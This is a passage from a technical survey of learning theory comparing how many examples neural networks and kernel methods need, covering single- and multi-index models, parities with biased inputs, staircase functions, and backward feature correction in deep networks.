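For p > 2, later doublings are faster, so the total is of order d^(p−1). For p = 1 or 2, the total is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved these rates in 2021. Smoothing, which averages the loss over weight vectors near w, reduces d^(p−1) to d^(p/2). *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes this as optimal for correlational learners, which use the labels only through averages of y times some function of x.

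### Transforming the labels

A learner that first applies a function T to the labels can do better, because T(g) may have a smaller information exponent than g. The generative exponent p* is the smallest information exponent that any such T can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states that, for polynomial g, p* is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise.

For example, take g(t) = t³ − 3t, where t is a standard Gaussian variable with E[t²] = 1, E[t⁴] = 3, E[t⁶] = 15, E[t⁸] = 105 and E[t¹⁰] = 945. Since g is He₃, its information exponent is 3. We can check that it has no He₁ part, because

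E[g(t)·t] = E[t⁴] − 3E[t²] = 3 − 3 = 0.

Cubing the labels changes this:

E[g(t)³·t] = E[t¹⁰] − 9E[t⁸] + 27E[t⁶] − 27E[t⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

So g³ has a He₁ part, and the generative exponent is 1. If g is even, no transformation of it has a He₁ part, because every function of g is also even and so has zero correlation with t.

Ordinary SGD can perform a transformation of this kind by itself if it visits each example twice. The first visit to (x, y) moves w by a multiple of ηy·x. Since ‖x‖² is about d, the neuron's input ⟨w, x⟩ changes by an amount proportional to ηyd. If η is around 1/d, this change is of constant size, and the gradient on the second visit contains a nonlinear function of y. *From Information to Generative Exponent* shows that in some cases, when the learning rate is too small, SGD moves from the rate set by p* to the slower one set by p.

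The table compares the number of examples needed for three polynomial targets of degree q, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The SGD rows count the examples needed to find w*, after which fitting g along that direction is a one-variable problem.

| Method | General rate | He₃ | He₁₀ | He₂ + He₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d^q | d³ | d¹⁰ | d¹⁰ |
| One-pass SGD | d^max(p−1, 1) | d² | d⁹ | d |
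| One-pass SGD with smoothing | d^max(p/2, 1) | d^1.5 | d⁵ | d |
| SGD, two visits per example | d^max(p*−1, 1) | d | d | d |

On He₁₀, one-pass SGD improves on a kernel method by only a factor of d. The gap in the last column is large because the network learns the direction early from the He₂ part and can then use it to learn He₁₀. A kernel method also learns the He₂ part from about d² examples, but that does not help it learn the rest.

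Other analyses of training give weaker rates, but networks still need fewer examples than kernels. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a bound of about d^(p/2+2) examples for a two-layer network trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For He₂ + He₁₀, this bound is d³, compared with d¹⁰ for kernels.

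Polynomial links have a generative exponent p* of at most 2, so about d examples are enough to learn them, which is close to the minimum for finding a vector of d numbers. Other links can have larger exponents, and the best rate for SQ algorithms is then d^(p*/2). *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) studies whether trained networks can match this rate. Earlier work had not shown that any gradient-based method could do so for p* ≥ 3.

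All of these gaps are polynomial because g is fixed as d grows. If p increases with d, one-pass SGD becomes super-polynomial too. A better choice is to keep p at 1 or 2 and let the degree q grow, so that the network's exponent of d stays at 1 while the kernel's increases. By the argument for slowly growing parameters, this can produce a super-polynomial separation if q grows slowly enough.

### Several hidden directions

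A multi-index model has r hidden directions instead of one. In Damian and colleagues' 2022 theorem, the target is a polynomial of degree p, and the network's entire advantage over tangent kernels comes from one gradient step on the inner weights.

The algorithm subtracts the best linear fit from the labels. The expected gradient for a neuron with weights w is then proportional to Hw plus smaller terms, where H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target does not change in directions outside the hidden subspace, so Hw always lies in that subspace. With the chosen learning rate and weight decay, the step cancels the old weights and leaves each neuron with approximately a multiple of Hw. The randomly initialized neurons now point in random directions within r dimensions instead of d. The algorithm then draws new random biases and fits only the outer weights, as in the random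 features model.

The term Hw has length of order 1/√d, and the rest is smaller by another factor of √d. Estimating Hw accurately enough takes about d² examples. Once the network has the right directions, learning a second polynomial on the same directions takes about rᵖ examples regardless of d, which is on the order of a thousand for r = 2 and p = 10.

The method requires H to have rank r. With one direction, this means that g has a He₂ part, which t³ − 3t lacks. Damian and colleagues prove that without the rank condition, correlational learners need very accurate averages to learn some polynomials of degree p. They argue heuristically that this takes d^(p/2) examples, and they apply the estimate to networks trained by gradient descent. The results on repeated visits show that this heuristic can fail when training reuses data. For t³ − 3t, the heuristic gives d^1.5 examples, but SGD with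 two visits needs about d.

Gradient descent can also find the hidden directions one at a time. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the inputs along three hidden directions. In the target z₁z₂z₃, all three appear together at order 3. In z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, gradient descent can learn z₁ from the first term, after which z₂ appears at order 1, and then z₃ does too. The leap exponent is the highest order needed at any stage, so it is 3 for the first target and 1 for the second. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a version that allows label transformations and computes it for several classes, including deep ReLU networks that depend on a few directions.

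The algorithms with the best known guarantees for these models were often specialized. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends near-optimal learning to standard networks trained by gradient descent. The exponent gap between networks and kernels can again grow with the target's degree.

### What a third layer adds

The networks above learn linear features, meaning directions in the input. Such features do not help with a target like g(xᵀAx), where A is a d × d matrix of full rank, because the target depends on all d directions. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) show in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that a three-layer network can learn the quadratic function xᵀAx as a feature and then fit g as a function of that feature.

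The inputs are uniform on a sphere. The eigenvalues of A must sum to zero, with none much larger than the others, so that xᵀAx is approximately Gaussian. The link g must also have a nonzero average slope. The first layer stays at its random initial weights, the second takes one gradient step, and the outer weights are then fit to the labels.

After that single step, the network computes a function of one learned feature, which is approximately the target with its degree-k part scaled by a factor of order d^(−k). The target has mean zero and no odd part, so the degree-2 part dominates the feature. The degree-2 part of g(xᵀAx) is close to a multiple of xᵀAx. Because the scaling shrinks this signal by a factor of about d², estimating it takes about d⁴ examples.

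If g is a polynomial of degree p, the target has degree 2p, and rotation-invariant kernels need about d^(2p) examples. At d = 100 and p = 5, ignoring constants, the kernels need 10²⁰ examples and the three-layer network needs 10⁸. The network's exponent is 4 for every fixed p, so this gap can also grow with the degree. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that two-layer networks need d^Ω(p) examples. They also note that the explicit bound in Safran and Lee's theorem on ball indicators is about d³⁶ examples, so their own bound is a large improvement.

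For g equal to the ReLU function minus a constant, and a particular A, they prove that a two-layer network can reach squared error ε only if its width or its largest weight is at least of order (dε)^(C/√ε) for some constant C. For any fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in d. But the three-layer network's error guarantee improves with d, down to order d^(−1/6), and a two-layer network would need super-polynomial width or weight size to match it. As with the single ReLU neuron, the gap becomes super-polynomial only when the allowed error shrinks as d grows.

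More recent work studies targets with several stages of hidden structure, where each layer can reduce the number of variables. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) uses Gaussian inputs and a first stage whose number of hidden directions grows as d raised to a power below 1. With √d directions, a cubic polynomial in them has about d^1.5 coefficients, compared with about d³ for a cubic in all d inputs. In one comparison, a two-layer network recovers the directions from about d^1.5 examples and can then fit the quadratic and cubic parts of the target. A third layer can reduce the dimension again, from the √d directions to a few nonlinear features. The paper trains the layers in order for its main theorem and also tests the usual training of all layers together.

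The exponents in such results are constants because the number of stages and the degree at each stage are fixed. How many examples a third layer saves is still partly conjectural. In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) replace gradient descent with spectral estimates (computed from the leading eigenvectors of matrices built from the data) and fit one layer at a time. Their analysis suggests that three-layer methods need fewer examples than two-layer methods, but it relies on an unproved conjecture that one of these spectral steps recovers the hidden features.

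## Super-polynomial separations from parities

Parities give one half of a super-polynomial separation, the lower bound for kernel methods. By the counting argument, a kernel method needs a number of examples proportional to C(d, k) to learn parities of k bits on uniform inputs, which is super-polynomial in d once k grows with d.

A small network can compute any one of them. The parity of k bits depends only on their sum, and it changes sign each time the sum goes up by 2. For three bits with sum s,

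parity = −1 + max(s + 3, 0) − 2·max(s + 1, 0) + 2·max(s − 1, 0),

which gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 at s = −3, −1, 1 and 3. In general, k ReLU neurons and a constant are enough, whatever d is. The hard part is to prove that gradient descent finds such weights in polynomial time, and on uniform inputs it doesn't.

### Gradient descent on uniform inputs

With uniform inputs and k of at least 2, no single bit is correlated with the label. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates the signal that remains in the gradient of one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which is trained to correlate with the label y. Up to sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of y·xᵢ over all inputs, with y·xᵢ replaced by zero when the input's bits have a negative sum. If bit i is relevant, y·xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits; otherwise it is a parity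 of k + 1 bits, and the average is smaller.

For d = 101 and k = 4, the gradient has magnitude about 0.0004 for a relevant bit and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one. Reducing the sampling noise to 0.0004 takes about three million examples, and in general this number grows like d^(k−1). A kernel method on the same problem needs about two million examples to halve its error, so the network has no real advantage here.

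Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose width depends on k but not on d can learn the parity this way, with of order dᵏ log d examples in every step. They also cite a general lower bound: if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise, every architecture needs d^Ω(k) steps. (Gaussian elimination escapes this bound because it does not work through gradients.)

In experiments with d up to 30 and k up to 4, many kinds of network solved the problem within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. In a million runs, none finished much earlier than usual, as some would have if the networks were guessing at random until they got lucky. The weights on the relevant bits were growing all along, but too slowly to affect the error at first.

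*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can represent the parity of all d bits. It proves that the loss has no spurious local minima of minimum norm, so a downhill path exists and bad local minima do not explain the hardness either. But from one point that training might reach, every downhill path has order at least d/2, which means that the loss is almost flat nearby.

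A wider network can manage with fewer examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure how wide a two-layer network effectively is by counting the independent directions among its neurons' outputs before training. They consider learners that leave the first layer alone when the gradient feedback is zero, and they assume nonnegative starting weights and fresh examples. For fixed k and up to logarithmic factors, the relevant bits become detectable once

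effective width × number of examples ≈ d^(k−1).

The construction gives each neuron a pool of s bits. A smaller pool produces a stronger signal, so about s^(k−1) examples are enough, but it takes about (d/s)^(k−1) neurons to cover all possible subsets. With d = 100 and k = 4, a single neuron that reads every bit needs about a million examples, while a thousand neurons that read ten bits each need about a thousand examples. The number of neurons times the number of examples is about a million in both cases, so extra width does not stop the exponent from growing with k.

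When k = log₂ d, both learners take super-polynomial time. To get a separation, theorists have to give gradient descent an easier signal to start from, which they have put in either the inputs or the target.

### Making the relevant bits detectable

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, put information about the relevant bits in the input distribution. Let S be the set of k relevant bits, with k odd. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the bits outside S are uniform, but the bits in S are all +1 or all −1, with probability 1/2 each. The label is always the parity of S.

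Since k is odd, the label on an input of the second type equals the common value of the relevant bits. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, while irrelevant bits have none. With d = 1,000, comparing every bit with the label on about 370 examples identifies all of S with probability at least 99%, whatever k is.

The proof has to show that gradient descent makes this comparison by itself. The network has two layers and a ReLU activation capped at 6, and training goes as follows.

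1. **The first step.** Daniely and Malach choose the learning rate and the penalty on the weights so that the first step cancels each neuron's random inner weights exactly and leaves only the gradient of the loss. The new weight on bit j is the neuron's outer weight times the average of y·xⱼ over the inputs that activate the neuron (again counting the others as zero). For relevant bits this average is large, because y·xⱼ is always 1 on the non-uniform half.
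2. **The irrelevant bits.** Their averages are tiny on the uniform half. On the other half they are exactly zero if the neuron's original weights on S add up to zero, because flipping all of S then changes the label without changing the neuron's input. At least one neuron in 14√k behaves this way and also meets the proof's other conditions. For k = 9 that is one in 42.
3. **The output layer.** Each of these neurons now computes approximately σ(τs + b), where s is the sum of the relevant bits and the slope τ varies from neuron to neuron. As in the three-bit formula, a weighted sum of such functions can equal the parity. The remaining steps are small enough that the inner weights barely move, so finding the outer weights is nearly a convex problem.

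With m pairs of neurons and T steps, the error is at most a constant times

k¹⁰/m + k⁸/√m + mk/√d + k²√m/T.

The theorem allows k up to order d^(1/10), but the bound is more restrictive. Ignoring constants, the second term is below 1 only if m exceeds k¹⁶, and the third only if d exceeds m²k², so d must exceed k³⁴. For k = 7, that is about 5 × 10²⁸ dimensions. The asymptotic claim still holds, since k can grow as log d or even as a small power of d, but the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic sizes. It also assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution, so it doesn't bound the number of examples needed.

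For fixed features, the lower bound follows from the uniform half of the inputs. The hinge loss max(1 − y·f(x), 0) is never less than 1 − y·f(x), so its average is at least 1 minus the correlation of f with the label. Take p features with values between −1 and 1 and weights of length at most B. By Bessel's inequality, their correlation with a k-bit parity on uniform inputs, averaged over all choices of S, is at most B√(p/C(d, k)). The average hinge loss on the full distribution is therefore at least

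½·(1 − B√(p/C(d, k))).

If k grows, the loss can be well below 1/2 on every target only if p or B is super-polynomial. Daniely and Malach state a weaker version, with 2ᵏ in place of the square root of C(d, k). Even this version is strong for moderate k. With k = 21, d = 1,000, a million features and B = 100, it implies that some target has a loss of at least 0.466.

They also tried a version with real images of handwritten digits in a row, where the label depends on whether the digits' sum is odd or even. With one digit, a network and several fixed-feature methods did about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the fixed-feature methods, including a version of the network held in the tangent-kernel regime, barely beat chance. All three digits are relevant in this task, so it tests whether a learner can combine features but not whether it can find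 a hidden subset.

### When the kernel must have an advantage

The trivial hinge loss is 1, so a lower bound near 1/2 still allows a kernel to learn something. Even a linear predictor learns something on Daniely and Malach's inputs. The sign of the sum of the relevant bits is correct on the entire non-uniform half and, for k = 21, on 59% of the uniform half, so its overall accuracy is 79%. Perhaps gradient descent can only amplify an advantage that the network's tangent kernel already has.

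*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* proves this if the network outputs 0 on every input before training. Suppose that training succeeds with any gradient estimates accurate to within τ, and that C bounds the size of the network's outputs and gradients. Then the tangent kernel at the starting weights can either remove at least a fraction (τ/C)² of the trivial squared error or match the accuracy that training guarantees.

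If the true gradient at the start were shorter than τ, zero would be an accurate enough estimate of it, and training might never leave its starting point. So the gradient must have length at least τ. The tangent-kernel predictor has the same gradient at that point, so a step along it also reduces the kernel predictor's error. Estimating a gradient from n examples gives a τ of order C/√n, so the guaranteed advantage is of order 1/n.

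The advantage can be that small, as it is for the paper's biased parities, where a fraction α of the inputs are biased and the rest are uniform. The biased bits are independent with mean 1/2, so on that fraction a product of j different bits has mean 2^(−j). Over the whole distribution, a relevant bit therefore has correlation α/2^(k−1) with the label, and an irrelevant bit has a quarter of that, α/2^(k+1). For k = log₂ d these are 2α/d and α/(2d), so telling them apart takes on the order of (d/α)² examples.

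With d = 1,024, k = 10 and α = 0.01, the sampling noise falls to the size of the difference after about five billion examples, whereas a kernel method needs more than 10²³ to halve its error. The separation is super-polynomial. Gradient descent reaches zero error, but on some targets kernels with polynomially many features, or polynomially long weights, can remove at most about a fraction α of the trivial error, where α can be one over any polynomial.

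The network in this proof is very artificial. It has d trainable weights and acts as a linear function while they are small. Once some of them pass a threshold, it outputs the parity of the corresponding bits, so one large gradient step solves the problem. But in the paper's experiments, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 neurons learned 7-bit parities with d = 128 when some of the inputs were biased.

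If the network does not start at 0, the kernel's advantage can disappear. In the paper's "leaky parities", a fraction 1 − α of the inputs are uniform with correct labels. The rest are copies of a single string, with +1 at every relevant position and −1 everywhere else, and their labels are uniformly random. No bit is correlated with the label. The tangent kernel at the starting weights has no advantage on these targets, and for any kernel of polynomial size there is a target on which its advantage is exponentially small.

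Gradient descent succeeds because the network starts by outputting −1 on every input. The labels average to 0, so this output is too low on average, and the gradient pushes it up. The gradient for each weight depends on the mean of the corresponding bit, which is α for relevant bits and −α for the others, so one step singles out the relevant bits without using any correlation between bits and labels. A network that starts at 0 cannot learn this class with polynomial resources, because its tangent kernel would then have at least an inverse-polynomial advantage, which is impossible here.

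If the input distribution were fixed and known, some kernel would again have an advantage. The paper's example is the average of the tangent kernels along the path that training would follow if every label were 0.

### Staircase functions

The other way to help gradient descent is to keep the inputs uniform and add easier terms to the target. The earlier target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, which gradient descent learns one direction at a time, has a counterpart on ±1 bits called a staircase:

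f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Once the network has learned one term, the next is the product of that term and a single new bit, so each stage has at most d candidates. For a ten-term staircase that ends in x₁x₂···x₁₀, with d = 30, the stages involve 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates in total. Learning the ten-bit parity without the lower-order terms involves 30,045,015 candidates.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison in *The staircase property*. A five-layer residual network learned the ten-term staircase almost perfectly, acquiring the terms in order of degree. With the same settings, it learned nothing when the target was the last term alone.

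Their definition covers more than single chains. A function has the staircase property if some bit can be dropped from each of its products of two or more bits to give another of its products, and if all its nonzero coefficients have absolute values between 1/M and M. They prove that a network can learn such a function in time polynomial in d, M and the number of terms, even if the degree is as high as d. The proof uses an unusual training method that adjusts one neuron at a time, layer by layer, with squared activations.

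Combined with the counting argument, this gives a super-polynomial separation on uniform inputs. The terms of a staircase are orthogonal, so in a staircase with ten terms, each carries a tenth of the variance. With d = 1,000 and a million examples, a kernel method captures at most 0.6% of the cubic term, on average over the ways to choose and order the relevant bits, and far less of the later terms. It therefore misses nearly all of the last eight terms, or almost 80% of the variance. If the number of terms grows as log d, a kernel method with any polynomial number of examples captures a vanishing share of the variance, while the network still runs in polynomial time.

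Abbe and colleagues conjecture that if a staircase function's low-degree terms are removed, ordinary networks trained by gradient descent fail to learn it, even in some cases where another learner that uses only approximate averages can succeed by starting from the product of all d bits and working down. For two-layer networks and a fixed number of relevant bits, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from about d examples with one-pass SGD. The condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not meet it, because x₁x₂x₃ introduces two new bits even when it comes after x₁.

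### Choosing the training distribution

Biased inputs and staircases are closely related. If every bit has mean 1/2, let zᵢ = xᵢ − 1/2, which has mean 0. Then

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2 + z₁z₂,

so a plain parity of biased bits is a staircase in the variables zᵢ. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, use this to learn parities that the network will face on uniform inputs. They leave the test distribution alone and change only the distribution of the training inputs.

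Medvedev and colleagues draw half of their training inputs uniformly, and in the other half each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d. Because −1 is so rare in the second half, parities of any size leave a detectable signal there. Even the product of all d bits has a mean of about e^(−2), or 0.14. A relevant bit's correlation with the label differs from an irrelevant bit's by at least about 0.27/d. A simple algorithm can use this gap to learn every parity from on the order of d² log d examples, for any test distribution and any fixed rate of random label errors below one half. Most researchers believe that, without the change of distribution, no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities.

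They also prove a version for gradient descent, with the layers trained one after the other and a slightly different training distribution. The bound grows as d⁹, which at d = 50 is 2 × 10¹⁵, more than the number of 25-bit parities on 50 bits. Ordinary SGD did much better in their experiment, where a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons learned a 25-bit parity out of 50 bits with up to 5% of the labels wrong. Training on uniform inputs alone failed. Training on biased inputs alone also failed, because what the network learned did not carry over to uniform inputs.

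The counting argument still applies to kernel methods trained on the same data, because the training inputs do not depend on the target and the parities are orthogonal under the test distribution. A million steps with 64 examples per step use 64 million examples, and there are 1.3 × 10¹⁴ parities of 25 bits out of 50. So any kernel method trained on those examples removes, on average, less than one millionth of the squared error on uniform inputs.

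The same approach works for k-juntas. A learner that uses only correlations with the label can learn them from a suitable training distribution with on the order of dk + 2ᵏ queries, which is polynomial for k = log₂ d. Vardi's hardness result for juntas does not conflict with this, because it assumes that the learner trains on the test distribution. The guarantee for gradient descent on juntas is weaker. It covers uniform test inputs and a randomly chosen bias for each bit, and its error bound contains constants that depend on k.

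### Does the distribution hand over the answer?

Under Daniely and Malach's distribution, two relevant bits agree on 75% of the inputs and any other pair agrees on 50%, so a learner can find S without using the labels. In the leaky parities, the mean of each bit shows whether it is in S.

Medvedev and colleagues show that if the training distribution may depend on the target, it can encode a description of the target, which a specially built network can decode by gradient descent. Every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes then becomes learnable. They call this "cheating", so their main definitions let the training distribution depend on the hypothesis class and the test distribution but not on the target.

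Under that restriction, if the learner may draw the training distribution at random, learning is equivalent, up to a small increase in the number of examples, to choosing a list of inputs in advance and asking for their labels. Polynomial-size circuits are then hard to learn again under standard cryptographic assumptions. Parities remain learnable, as do staircases on uniform inputs and the biased parities. In all three cases the training inputs contain no information about S, so the learner has to get S from the labels and the objection does not apply.

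The lower bounds mean that even when the inputs reveal S, a fixed set of features cannot exploit that information, although it is available to any learner that adapts its features to the data.

A narrower version of the objection holds for most of these examples. When single bits are correlated with the label, a learner can use those correlations to find the relevant bits and then run a kernel method on those bits alone, without a network. The kernel method needs only d features when k = log₂ d. The theorems therefore separate learners that choose their features after seeing data from learners that choose them before. They give no reason to prefer a neural network to other methods that select variables.

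How often real data make learning easier in this way is an empirical question. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) studies inputs whose coordinates form clusters, where the number of examples a network needs can be almost independent of d. The paper also reports experiments in which networks were trained to predict a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Beyond 200 input coordinates, adding more barely changed the number of examples needed for a given accuracy. Parities are hard to learn on uniform independent bits, which lack this redundancy between coordinates.

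## A super-polynomial separation from layered composition

In the parity separations, the learner has to find a hidden set of relevant bits. *Backward Feature Correction*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, instead gets a super-polynomial separation from targets built from layers of hidden intermediate functions. Each layer applies quadratic functions to the results of earlier layers, and the number of layers grows with d.

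### The target and the theorem

The inputs are Gaussian, with d independent coordinates. The target is itself a network, with the activation σ(z) = z²:

- G₁(x) lists the squares of the d coordinates, each minus its mean.
- For ℓ ≥ 2, each entry of G_ℓ(x) is the square of a weighted sum of entries from earlier layers. There are k_ℓ entries.
- The output is one number, α₂·sum(G₂(x)) + … + α_L·sum(G_L(x)), where α₂ = 1 and the later weights get smaller.

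Squaring doubles the degree, so G_ℓ is a polynomial of degree 2^ℓ and the whole target has degree 2^L.

The learner is a network of the same form with more neurons in each layer. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if L grows more slowly than log log d, a variant of SGD reaches squared error ε² with probability at least 0.99. The time and the number of examples are polynomial in d/ε, with an exponent that does not depend on L. Kernel methods, linear regression on fixed features, and two-layer networks whose activations are polynomials of degree at most 2^L need d^Ω(2^L) examples, features or neurons on some of these targets, even to reach an error of d^(−0.01).

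The kernel bound uses the same counting argument. In the hard targets, every layer has a single neuron, and its weights on the inputs and their squares select random sets of p = 2^(L−1) coordinates. Each coordinate is its size times its sign, and the squares in G₁ do not depend on the signs, so the target has degree only p in the signs. It contains one product of p different signs, which is the parity of the coordinates that feed directly into the second layer. With at most C(d, p)/1000 examples, any kernel method fails to learn this parity on at least 99% of the targets.

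Like the parities with detectable bits, these particular targets would be easy for a learner that selects variables. At most (L − 1)·2^L coordinates matter, or 16 for L = 3. All the weights are nonnegative, so the label is positively correlated with xᵢ² for every relevant coordinate and uncorrelated with it for the others. Once the learner has found the relevant coordinates, a kernel method needs at most 735,471 features for L = 3 (the monomials of degree up to 8 in 16 variables), regardless of d.

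The separation also depends on the allowed error. Kernel methods learn this class in polynomial time for any constant error, because G₂ has degree 4, so they can fit it from at most about d⁴ examples, and the theorem's assumptions make the contribution of all later layers go to zero as d grows. As with the single ReLU neuron, kernel methods become inefficient only when the error has to shrink as d grows, here like d^(−0.01).

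### How training corrects the lower layers

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the mechanism with small polynomials such as

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

This target has degree 8, and with d = 100 there are about 3.3 × 10¹¹ monomials of degree 8. However, x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ is a quadratic function of the squared coordinates, which have only 5,050 pairwise products. The rest of the target is a quadratic function of x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and x₃². A learner could therefore learn one quadratic function, treat the result as a new input, and learn another. Allen-Zhu and Li call this forward feature learning.

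The difficulty is that the lower layer fits the whole target, including the part meant for the layer above. It can only produce polynomials of degree 4, and the best such fit to the whole target is not x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. For Gaussian inputs we can calculate part of the difference. Expanding the last term gives 0.2x₁⁴x₃². In Hermite polynomials,

x₁⁴ = He₄(x₁) + 6He₂(x₁) + 3 and x₃² = He₂(x₃) + 1,

so x₁⁴x₃² contains 6He₂(x₁)He₂(x₃), which has degree 4. The best fit includes this piece, with coefficient 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The lower layer therefore picks up a term 1.2x₁²x₃² that does not belong to the feature it should learn. Allen-Zhu and Li call this overfitting, but it has nothing to do with a shortage of data, since it happens even with unlimited examples. With α in place of 0.1, the coefficient is 12α, so the mistake is proportional to the size of the upper term.

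A second polynomial shows how the mistake goes away:

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + α(x₂⁴ + x₄)².

1. On its own, the lower layer might learn (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)², which is off by about α.
2. The upper layer takes these two flawed squares as inputs and fits α((x₁² + αx₃²)² + x₃)² + α((x₂² + αx₄²)² + x₄)². Its inputs are off by α, and the factor α in front shrinks the effect, so the result is within about α² of the true upper part.
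3. The unexplained part of the target has now dropped from α to α². Since the lower layer is still training, it has less to overfit, and it moves to something like (x₁² + α²x₃²)² + (x₂² + α²x₄²)².
4. The upper layer now has better inputs, so its own fit improves, which helps the lower layer again.

Each round of this process, called backward feature correction, multiplies the error by about α. With α = 0.1, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, and it can become as small as we like. The 2019 theorem about residual networks had no such step, which is why its error stopped at α².

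The lower layer could also learn the right function in a form that the next layer can't use. The sum ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)² equals x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, but no quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and these two squares gives the upper part of the target. Extra neurons in the lower layer solve this problem. If it contains at least three neurons of the form (aᵢx₁² + bᵢx₂²)² with random aᵢ and bᵢ, weighted sums of them can produce x₁⁴, x₂⁴ and x₁²x₂² separately, so the next layer can form the terms required for the target.

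In the general theorem, suppose that the first ℓ layers together have reached squared error ε². The features in any layer j ≤ ℓ then match the target's features, up to a rotation, with squared error of order

(α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²)/α_j².

Take L = 4 with α₂ = 1, α₃ = 0.1 and α₄ = 0.01. While only layer 2 trains, its features can be off by about 0.1. This error falls to about 0.01 after layer 3 has trained, and to about ε after layer 4 has. The bound holds only along the path that SGD follows. Other networks may have an equally small prediction error but the wrong features, and the proof shows that training never reaches them.

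### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires the layers' contributions to shrink with depth, with α_{ℓ+1}/α_ℓ ≤ d^(−1/C^ℓ) for a constant C. An error e in one layer's features becomes an error of about e·α_{ℓ+1}/α_ℓ in the next layer's contribution, so a small ratio keeps errors from building up. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that real data behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, while going from depth 7 to depth 8 adds less than one percentage point. This shows diminishing returns from depth, but not that the labels come from a hierarchy of the assumed form.

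Layer ℓ of the target may have at most d^(1/C^(ℓ+C₁)) neurons, for integers C > C₁ ≥ 2, so the width limit shrinks with depth. The required gap between α_ℓ and α_{ℓ+1} grows with the widths of the layers from ℓ upwards, so wide upper layers would have to contribute even less.

**Skip links.** From layer 3 on, each layer must take input from the layer just below it and, through a skip link, from at least one layer three or more levels down. The proof recovers the weights from the coefficients of the learned polynomial, starting with the highest degree, but the highest-degree coefficients alone don't uniquely determine the weights. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ could come from multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ or x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. A skip link adds products of a deep feature and a shallow one, which resolve the ambiguity.

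**Staged training.** The algorithm starts training another layer each time the loss falls below a set threshold. The earlier layers keep training, so backward correction can still happen. In their image experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li got nearly identical results by training all layers from the start, but the proof covers only the staged version.

**An SVD warm start.** Each layer of the learner has a wide set of weights and a narrow copy, whose k_ℓ features are the input to the layers above. The wide set makes the optimization tractable, but an error of e in fitting the target could become an error of √e in the wide set's features. Compressing those features into the narrow copy brings the error back to e. The algorithm creates each narrow copy once, using a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best low-rank approximation of a matrix. Gradient steps then train both sets of weights,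 and a penalty keeps them consistent.

The algorithm also caps the square activation at large values during training. Without the cap, the proof would need about d^(2^L) examples to guarantee that the training error of every possible network is close to its test error, which would remove the advantage over kernels. The learner needs approximate values of the α's and the pattern of skip links, both of which it can find in polynomial time by trying all the options.

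### Layer-by-layer training and repeated kernels

Allen-Zhu and Li argue, without proof, that layer-by-layer training and repeated kernel methods fail on this class because neither corrects its early layers. They add that repeated kernel methods might fail even with a correction step, because accurate predictions guarantee accurate features only along SGD's path.

Their image experiments show that correcting the lower layers later in training matters in practice. They trained the first 11 layers of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), froze some of these layers, and then trained the rest.

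| Layers frozen after the first stage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 69.9% |
| 1 to 7 | 74.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.4% |
| none | 79.4% |

The correction changed the weights only slightly. In the first 11 layers, the average correlation between a neuron's weights with and without the correction was 0.96.

Two later experiments differ on how general the problem is. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) found on CIFAR-10 that adding layers made the classes easier to separate under joint training but not under layer-by-layer training. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026), which trained networks without labels, found that the gap depends on width. Widening an eight-layer convolutional network 16 times raised accuracy by 12.01 points under layer-by-layer training and by 0.07 points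 under joint training. In one setting, at 32 times the original width, layer-by-layer training was more accurate, although for the widest eight-layer networks the best accuracy at any point in training was still higher with joint training. Wide layers may keep enough information for later layers to work around poor features.

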